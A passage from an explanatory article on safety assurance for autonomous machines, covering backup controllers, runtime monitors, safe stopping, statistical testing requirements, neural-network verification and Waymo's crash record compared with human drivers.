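*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this waste by recalculating the set during operation and choosing among several backup controllers. The method kept a physical mobile robot safe when researchers deliberately introduced faults. The robot was following a path, which equations describe well, but streets and busy workshops are harder to describe this way. For a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, Nesti and colleagues instead used simple limits on speed and distance to obstacles.

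The learned controller and its backup also ran on one chip, which software divided into two isolated parts. If the learned controller crashes, responds late or comes under cyberattack, the backup keeps running. A power failure would still stop both controllers, so the brakes should apply automatically when the power goes off.

A backup for perception is harder to build than one for balance, but it is possible for a narrow task. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system that looks for obstacles in lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses. The system can't tell a person from a post, but because it uses geometry instead of a trained model, engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle above a certain minimum height, which increases with distance.

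Suppose the minimum height at which the system is certain to detect an obstacle is 10 centimetres, plus 1 centimetre for every metre of distance (the figures are invented). The delivery van from the earlier sections needs about 21 metres to stop at 50 kilometres an hour, and at that distance the minimum height is 31 centimetres. A person lying in the road might be 25 centimetres high, so the system is certain to detect them only within 15 metres. To be sure of stopping in that distance, the van would have to stay below about 40 kilometres an hour.

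### When one cause defeats both

Suppose a learned planner makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses 1% of such errors. If the two fail independently, dangerous errors get through at a rate of 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is at the upper limit for SIL 1.

Now suppose a tenth of the planner's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use. Those errors all get through, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The monitor still catches 99% of the rest, so they add 0.9 × 10⁻³ × 0.01, or 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 11 times the rate for independent failures.

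Improving the monitor hardly helps. If it missed only 0.1% of the other errors, the total would still be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. If shared causes accounted for a hundredth of the errors instead of a tenth, the total would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A mediocre monitor with its own sensor can therefore be more useful than an excellent one that uses the planner's camera.

Engineers combine different kinds of sensor because they fail in different conditions. Darkness affects a camera but not lidar, and radar works well in fog that scatters laser light. The designer still has to decide what the machine does when sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports a person, it misses fewer people but brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both do, it has fewer false alarms but misses everyone that either sensor misses.

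*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a monitor that treats disagreement between different perception models as a warning, but the monitor has had only qualitative tests so far.

Independence is difficult to preserve once a backup needs more information. The van can't brake for every object within its stopping distance, so its backup has to work out which are in the van's path. Bansal and colleagues let the lidar system use lane markings found by a learned component, which designers of safety systems normally avoid. They set out conditions under which the original guarantee still holds, the simplest being that the lane detector is independent of the learned obstacle detector. By their definition, two functions are independent if neither passes information to the other, even when both use the same sensor data. But low sun might hide a pedestrian from the learned obstacle detector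 and also shift the detected lane, and the backup could then treat the pedestrian as outside the van's path.

### Monitors for conditions, inputs and the model itself

A runtime monitor has to detect problems without having the correct answer to compare against. The safety case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide monitoring among three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and add recovery actions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that monitors need to detect unfamiliar inputs and also check such things as the flow of data and how long the model takes to respond.

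Some monitors work well on faults that engineers can describe in advance. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 written requirements covering, for example, where it may grip and how hard. Monitors detected the faults that researchers introduced. Hardware tests also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

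Errors in perception are much harder to catch. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing:

- The operating-conditions monitor uses other instruments to check that the aircraft's position and angles are within the operational design domain (ODD).
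- The unfamiliar-image monitor measures four properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects pictures with values that were rare in training.
- The model-behaviour monitor compares values inside the network with those it produced for correct detections during training.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures, some outside the operational design domain (ODD). Without a monitor, the network missed the runway or marked it too inaccurately in 20.2% of the pictures. The percentages below are calculated from the test results.

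| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the wrong answers, but they also rejected so many correct ones that the answers they accepted were only slightly more reliable than before, as the last column shows. The first two monitors did barely better than rejecting pictures at random. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many correct answers are not ready for safety-critical systems.

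The unfamiliar-image monitor was deliberately simple, and it did better when the researchers damaged the pictures. With moderate blur, it let no errors through because it rejected every picture, including the 58% that the network would have got right. With a medium-strength blur like that of frosted glass, it caught only about 16% of the errors. The network can be right about pictures that look strange and wrong about ones that look ordinary.

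Results on the road are no better. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a car's lidar detector has missed a road user ahead. The monitor uses the detector's internal activity over four successive scans, spanning 1.5 seconds. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 test scans.

| Share of bad scans caught | Share of good scans that raise a false alarm |
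|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, only about 18% of alarms would be genuine. With two scans a second, as in the test data, the car would get more than one false alarm every second. To catch 99%, the monitor would have to flag over 90% of good scans. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor as one source of evidence among several, not as a safety mechanism by itself.

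A simpler method, using the detector's own confidence scores, did worse than chance in the same test. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because misses tend to occur in crowded scenes, where the detector also gives some of the other objects very high confidence scores. It typically has no score for a person it missed completely.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when a monitor checks many times a second, as with the stop-sign detector in the previous section. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) therefore limits the chance of any false alarm over a whole run to a set level, such as 5%. Its monitor tests whether a learned boundary between safe and unsafe states still holds, and raises an alarm only when enough evidence has accumulated that it doesn't. The limit covers only false alarms, so developers need separate evidence of how quickly the monitor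 detects a boundary that has failed.

### Who monitors the monitor?

The monitor in *TRIM* is a learned component, so its developers face the same questions about training data and distribution shift as the detector's developers. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Engineers can still use ordinary instruments where these are enough. Rules that check a position or an angle are easy to verify, but Dario and colleagues couldn't check for fog this way because their data contained no weather information.

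A monitor that interprets more of the scene can also be too slow. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares ways of checking whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches the path it plans. A monitor based on fixed rules needed about 2 milliseconds per check but scored lowest for accuracy. Alternatives that use another AI model as a judge must keep up with ten new plans a second. One did so with the judge running on a remote server, but a car could lose its connection to that server in a tunnel. The comparison of false alarms includes only nine unsafe cases, too few to rank the monitors with much confidence.

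### What a needless stop costs

In a factory, a needless stop mostly wastes time, but frequent stops can also make the robot less safe by tempting workers to bypass the safeguard. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes many needless stops to the usual assumption that a person keeps moving at a constant speed. Its method uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot will get if the robot brakes, so the robot can slow down or move aside instead of halting. This should reduce needless stops, but the safety system then depends on measuring acceleration correctly.

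On a road, a needless stop can cause a crash. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sudden stops leads to a rear-end collision (an invented figure). With one false alarm an hour, a monitor that always brakes hard would cause 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour. With ten false alarms an hour, it would cause 10⁻³ collisions per hour, the same as the rate of dangerous errors from the unmonitored planner in the earlier example.

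A milder first response reduces this drawback. A van could slow down after a weak alarm and stop only if the alarm persists. The older version of the lidar backup could respond only with a full stop. Bansal and colleagues' version instead sends the constraint back to the learned planner, which can propose another manoeuvre. The backup checks the new proposal and stops the vehicle only if that one is unsafe too, so the planner still cannot overrule the check.

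### Finding a safe place to stop

A machine that can't continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being stopped at the roadside with its hazard lights on. The right state depends on the machine and where it is. A robot arm can usually hold still, but if it has trapped someone's hand against a table, it needs to release the hand. A drone can't safely switch off in the air. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal.

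A driverless van can stop in its lane quickly and with little perception, but this is dangerous just past a bend, on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. Pulling over is usually safer, but the van has to find a gap and check for cyclists, possibly with the sensor that has just failed. Engineers can program the van to keep updating a stopping path while everything works, so that it has a recent one to follow when something fails. That path is valid for only a few seconds, and it doesn't account for a child who runs out after the failure.

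Pulling over can also do harm if the vehicle has misunderstood what happened. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. After a collision, a system should therefore confirm that nobody is trapped before it moves again.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by making failures less abrupt. A van with a second camera and a second braking circuit can lose one of either and still drive slowly to a safe place. If the van has no such backups, an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes motorways and tunnels at least limits the number of places where a sudden stop would be very dangerous.

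### Help from a distance

A person in a control room can help a vehicle that has stopped and can't work out how to proceed. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a route, and the vehicle still drives itself. Remote driving, where the person steers and brakes, depends much more on the connection.

Remote help is not fast enough to prevent most collisions. If sending the video and the command takes half a second in total and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, a van at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres before it responds. The vehicle has to be safe without help for at least those two seconds, and for much longer if the connection fails.

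Remote help can also fail for the same reason as the model. A helper who relies on the van's dirty camera gets the same poor picture. Staffing is another weak point, because one event can make many vehicles need help at once. Suppose 100 vans each need two minutes of help an hour (the figures are invented). Five helpers can normally handle those 200 minutes of work. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 50 vans request help together, the last ones wait 18 minutes. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a similar backlog of requests from Waymo's robotaxis, and cars stood blocking junctions.

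An operator can reduce the backlog by letting vehicles handle more situations without permission, but this removes human checks on the model. Where those checks matter, the operator needs either enough staff for the busiest hour or a rule that takes vehicles off the road before the backlog gets too large.

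## How much testing is enough?

A machine with monitors, backups and remote help will still fail sometimes, and whoever approves it needs to know how often. The direct way to find out is to run it and count the failures. But confirming a failure rate as low as safety standards require takes longer than almost any developer can wait.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has a small probability p of failing dangerously in each hour of use, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−np). For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a machine with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

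e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3/p

The same calculation, with p at 1%, gives the 299 specimens for an A-basis value. The 95% confidence level means that a machine with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular machine's failure rate is below p.

The rule gives 30 million hours of testing for a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3. One machine running day and night would take about 3,400 years. A thousand identical machines would take 3.4 years, provided nobody changed them during that time.

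*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

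If one failure occurs, the tester needs the probability of zero or one failures to be 5%. Solving e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 4.7.

| Failures during the test | Exposure needed | For 10⁻⁷ per hour | For the US road death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 30 million hours | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 47 million hours | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 63 million hours | 578 million miles |
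| 3 | 7.8/p | 78 million hours | 711 million miles |

The tester should choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for no failures but extends the test to 4.7/p after the first one gives a bad machine two chances to pass. A machine with failure rate p would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A fleet safer than human drivers can also fail a test that allows no deaths. A fleet twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. They found that it would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. In practice, only a fleet already in service, such as Waymo's, can accumulate even hundreds of millions of miles.

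### A million pictures are not a million tests

Developers of a learned component can easily test it on a million pictures. By the rule of three, a million pictures without an error would put the error rate below 3 in a million only if each picture were an independent draw from the conditions the component will operate in.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces a million in about 28 hours, and neighbouring pictures are nearly identical. If the car meets a new situation every ten seconds, the million pictures show only 10,000 situations. If the detector gives the same answer throughout each situation, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 100 times weaker. If its errors within a situation are only partly correlated, the limit falls in between. To account for this, statisticians often divide the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation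 between errors within a group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, a million pictures provide about as much information as 20,000 independent ones.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a safety monitor as one test, however many sensor readings went into it. They accept that successive decisions may be linked, so treating the tests as independent is at best an approximation.

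A test set may contain no examples of a rare case. If 1 situation in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 10,000 situations contains none. A detector that misses every wheelchair user could then get a perfect score on that sample.

A model's error does not always cause an accident. A detector that misses a person in one picture may find them in the next, or the person may step back. To work out an accident rate from an error rate, developers have to estimate how often people are in danger, how often the detector misses them for long enough to risk a collision, and how often nothing else prevents it.

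The kind of error matters too. In an invented log from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in dry daytime city driving, with two false alarms and two misses. Its overall error rate is 0.008%, but if only 100 of those decisions called for the monitor to step in, it missed 2% of the dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from a log that records failures but not their type. Errors are also hard to label, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

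### Counting what engineers already believe

The rule of three does not account for what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. But when a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which nobody can fully justify.

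Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to RAND's problem. If an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers, the least favourable case places the other 10% of the probability just above the human rate.

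The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If p is human drivers' rate of deaths per mile, n miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^(0.99np). Raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1 therefore takes ln(19/9) ÷ 0.99p miles, or 69 million, which is a quarter of RAND's figure. The table adds two more starting beliefs, 95% and 50%, to the two that Zhao and colleagues give.

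| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

How much testing is needed depends almost entirely on the assessor's confidence beforehand. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road test at all, but must justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing so with a simple safety subsystem that has no learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A warehouse truck could have one, but the delivery van could not rely on one fully.

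If a death occurs during testing, the conservative method loses its advantage and requires more miles than the 4.7/p rule, because the death is strong evidence against the optimistic belief. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles when it starts from 90% confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under the 4.7/p rule.

The approach is more practical for machines with less demanding targets. If the limit is one failure per 1,000 miles and there is 90% confidence that the machine is already ten times better than that, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

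### What an update does to the evidence

All these totals assume that the machine stays the same during testing. RAND's hundred cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month, so if their developer updated the software monthly, each version would be driven far less than 275 million miles. To reach that total within a month, the fleet would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night.

A strict assessor would start counting miles again after each update, but that discards useful evidence. Carrying over every mile assumes that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles the new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs no more miles when the assessor is certain, about 19 million more at 99% confidence, and about 170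 million more at 80%.

Oddly, the last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch. This is because the calculation includes no 90% belief about the new version itself, only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with separate grounds for confidence in the new version should use them.

Moving an unchanged car to new conditions has a similar effect. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give a numerical example of a car tested in one city in autumn and winter that will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no less safe. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter testing adds little, because it can't remove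 the doubt about whether winter results apply to summer.

### Choosing the hard cases

Most miles are uneventful, so developers can learn more per test by staging difficult scenarios. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles (an invented figure). If a vehicle passes 3,000 staged tests of this scenario without a collision, developers can be 95% confident that its chance of hitting the child is below 1 in 1,000. That means fewer than one such collision per 100 million miles. Showing the same thing by ordinary driving would take 300 million miles without such a collision.

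The saving depends on whether the staged tests resemble what children really do and whether the developer's estimate of how often they run out is right. If they run out ten times as often as estimated, the true limit is ten times worse. The result covers only this type of scenario, so the developer has to add the limits for all the others. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither scenarios nor miles are always the better test. Ordinary driving does include situations that nobody thought to put in the catalogue.

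Coverage measures are meant to show how complete the catalogue is. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two, from De Gelder and colleagues. One estimates how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the recorded driving covers, and the other estimates how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue's categories. A catalogue could score 100% on the second measure and still omit every situation that did not occur during recording.

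*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) explains another approach, which treats scenarios as balls drawn from an urn, with a colour for each category, and calculates how many draws it takes to see every colour. The rule of three applies here too, so a category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios needs about 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. With 100 categories that rare, a 95% chance of seeing them all requires about 76,000 recordings. The calculation depends on how rare the rarest category is, which developers don't know if they have never seen it.

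Industry has not agreed on how much testing is enough. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said they had no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research for industry, found only one study on the completeness of tests for end-to-end driving systems. Practitioners liked that study's approach but still had trouble defining a coverage target.

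### Simulated miles

Simulation is cheap and puts nobody at risk. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, roughly 500 for every mile it had driven on the road. Simulated miles count as safety evidence only if the vehicle would have behaved the same way on a real road.

Developers check a simulator against reality by running the same test in both. They might brake a real van on a wet track, repeat the manoeuvre in the simulator at the same speed and grip, and compare the stopping distances. They can then give the detector real and simulated pictures of the same scene to see whether it misses the same people. Finally, they check whether the van passes or fails both tests alike. A 10-centimetre error in stopping distance matters if the real van stops 5 centimetres from a pedestrian, but hardly at all if it stops 5 metres away.

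Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared types of test using a small physical vehicle, fitted with a camera and lidar, and its digital copy. The tests covered two driving systems, one modular and one end-to-end, on indoor courses with real obstacles. Some failures appeared in one type of test and not in another, and Lambertenghi traced them to differences in how the vehicle moved, what it perceived or how it behaved.

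*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed 235 studies of such differences, selected from 4,195 publications. It concludes that narrowing a difference does not by itself make test results credible. Researchers also have to show which differences could change a test's verdict.

The number of scenarios repeated in the real world limits what simulation results can show. Suppose a van passes 60 scenarios in simulation and then passes the same 60 on a track. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the simulator's passes could still be failures in reality. A billion simulated passes would not lower that 5%, so simulation alone can't support a claim of one failure in a million. Developers can still use the simulator to find failures, because they can check each one on the track.

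### Near misses and minor crashes

Developers can also count injuries or crashes, which are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 3.9 million failure-free miles to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes. RAND's hundred cars could drive the longer distance in about two months. But to infer a death rate from these results, an assessor has to assume that a driverless car's crashes are as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. That assumption would be wrong for a car that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian when travelling fast.

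Near misses are even more common. A typical measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Analysts use extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events, to fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash.

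In an invented example, a fleet records 1,000 encounters per million miles in which a vehicle comes within 2 seconds of a collision, 100 within 1.5 seconds and 10 within 1 second. The count falls tenfold with each half second, so extending the pattern gives one encounter within 0.5 seconds and 0.1 crashes per million miles. If the count fell only sixfold in each of the last two steps, there would be nearly three times as many crashes, but the three recorded counts would be the same.

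*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anis and colleagues that used this method, with data from autonomous vehicles' sensors, to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That assumption is reasonable for a driver who brakes a little late, but much less so for a learned detector that overlooks someone completely. The car then doesn't brake at all, and if the person jumps clear, its log may contain no near miss. Zhao and colleagues also reject a related shortcut, extrapolating from how often human safety drivers take over. They consider that trend useful for planning but not for safety decisions.

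### What mathematicians can prove about a network

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a network's output is acceptable for every input in a defined range, instead of testing the network on a large sample of inputs.

Most of the best tools work by calculating bounds. Suppose one unit in a network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool carries such bounds through every layer, and if even the worst possible final output is correct, this proves that the network is correct for every input in the range. The bounds are often too wide because the tool doesn't fully account for how units depend on each other. It then splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation, which can take a very long time.

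Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Four of its results show the range:

| Network | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | The advice obeys set rules throughout a range of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
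| Simplified object detector | Pictures of 52 by 52 pixels | It still finds the object after small changes to the picture | 66 proved, 6 undecided |
| General image classifier | 138 million parameters | The answer stays the same after small changes to between 1 and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The answer stays the same after small changes to every pixel | None proved, 36 disproved, 9 undecided |

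Proofs about large networks are therefore possible, but only of narrow properties. Each of the 18 proofs for the image classifier covers one picture and slight changes to it. They don't show that the network recognises dogs, and no proof can show that a detector finds every pedestrian until someone defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The aircraft network is better suited to proof because its five inputs are physical quantities, such as distance and speed, which engineers can use to write meaningful safety rules.

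Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to withstand brightness changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, got 57% of ordinary pictures right. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for only 35% of the pictures.

The tools can be wrong too. The organisers marked 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers, and one of the winner's, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108 cases with no marked errors. In the long term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

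Retraining a network invalidates the proofs about it, just as it weakens earlier test results. But repeating the proofs takes much less time than repeating the test miles. The 186 aircraft cases had a combined time limit of six hours.

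## What does the road record of driverless vehicles show?

Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven far enough for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. These were still its latest figures in late November.

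The table gives the approximate numbers of crashes behind these percentages, some of them calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
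| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise percentage, but they still suggest a very large improvement if the benchmark is right. The 95% confidence interval for the fleet's true average over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is a reduction of about 85% to 99% from the benchmark.

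Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 crashes may include many in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo. They also include any that a Waymo helped cause by braking needlessly.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

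Suppose human drivers in a county have one injury crash per million miles in the suburbs and five downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 1.8 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does only 30% of its driving in the suburbs, the fair benchmark is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5, or 3.8. Comparing Waymo with the county average would make it look about twice as dangerous as it is.

Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so it divides the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction for Waymo's cars would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may slightly understate its cars' advantage.

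The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's mileage covers only its own car in a collision, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the right comparison. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the crash rate for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

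Crashes are more frequent per mile late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Waymo also takes the severity of a crash from the police report, and marks it as unknown if it can't get the report. If three crashes of unknown severity turned out to be serious, the 95% reduction would become 90%.

### Is the average driver the right comparison?

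The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo responds that they are all part of the traffic its cars join, so a comparison with the average shows how the cars affect present-day safety. That comparison is sensible for a city deciding whether it wants robotaxis, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a comparison with similar drivers, and nobody has the mileage data to make it.

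Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Having newer cars therefore explains little of the difference.

A Waymo has no driver to injure and often no passengers, which lowers the injury count even without better driving. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

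Anyone can download the crash list and mileage to repeat the calculation, and Waymo's researchers have published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal. But the researchers chose the benchmark, so a count by somebody else is useful.

### The insurers' study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

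The researchers used the crash reports that driverless car companies had to send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which few human drivers would report. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then dropped cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An airbag deployment counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

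The researchers counted only 22% of the crashes as reportable. Waymo had 89 of these, including 64 without a human driver over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's driverless cars had about two-thirds fewer. This result depends on how the researchers judged each report, but if they had counted 96 driverless crashes as reportable instead of 64, the reduction would still have been 52%.

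For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two counts are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The results for individual cities agree less well.

| | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: reduction in injury crashes | IIHS: reduction in police-reportable crashes |
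|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not included |

The Austin figure from IIHS means little, because Waymo had only just begun limited service there. The "90% safer" figure for San Francisco comes from a human benchmark more than three times as high as the one for Phoenix, while Waymo's own crash rate there is close to its rate elsewhere. Much of the difference between cities therefore comes from the human drivers. The two studies also count different crashes in different years, and IIHS describes no adjustment for which parts of a city the cars used. Waymo does make that adjustment, and is probably right to.

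### What neither study covers

Neither study gives a crash rate for any company other than Waymo, and Waymo's results are not evidence that a competitor's cars are safe. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, which has since left the business, and 10 involving Zoox, but only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Zoox's 10 crashes could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on whether its cars drove 10 million miles or 100,000.

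Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where its cars have not yet driven enough for a statistical test. It pools data from every software version since driverless service began. Recent versions count most because mileage has grown, but a fault introduced last month would hardly affect the result.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. At the US average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to around three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, although the average for city streets may be different. Waymo includes deaths in its serious category and says it does not yet have enough miles to analyse them separately.

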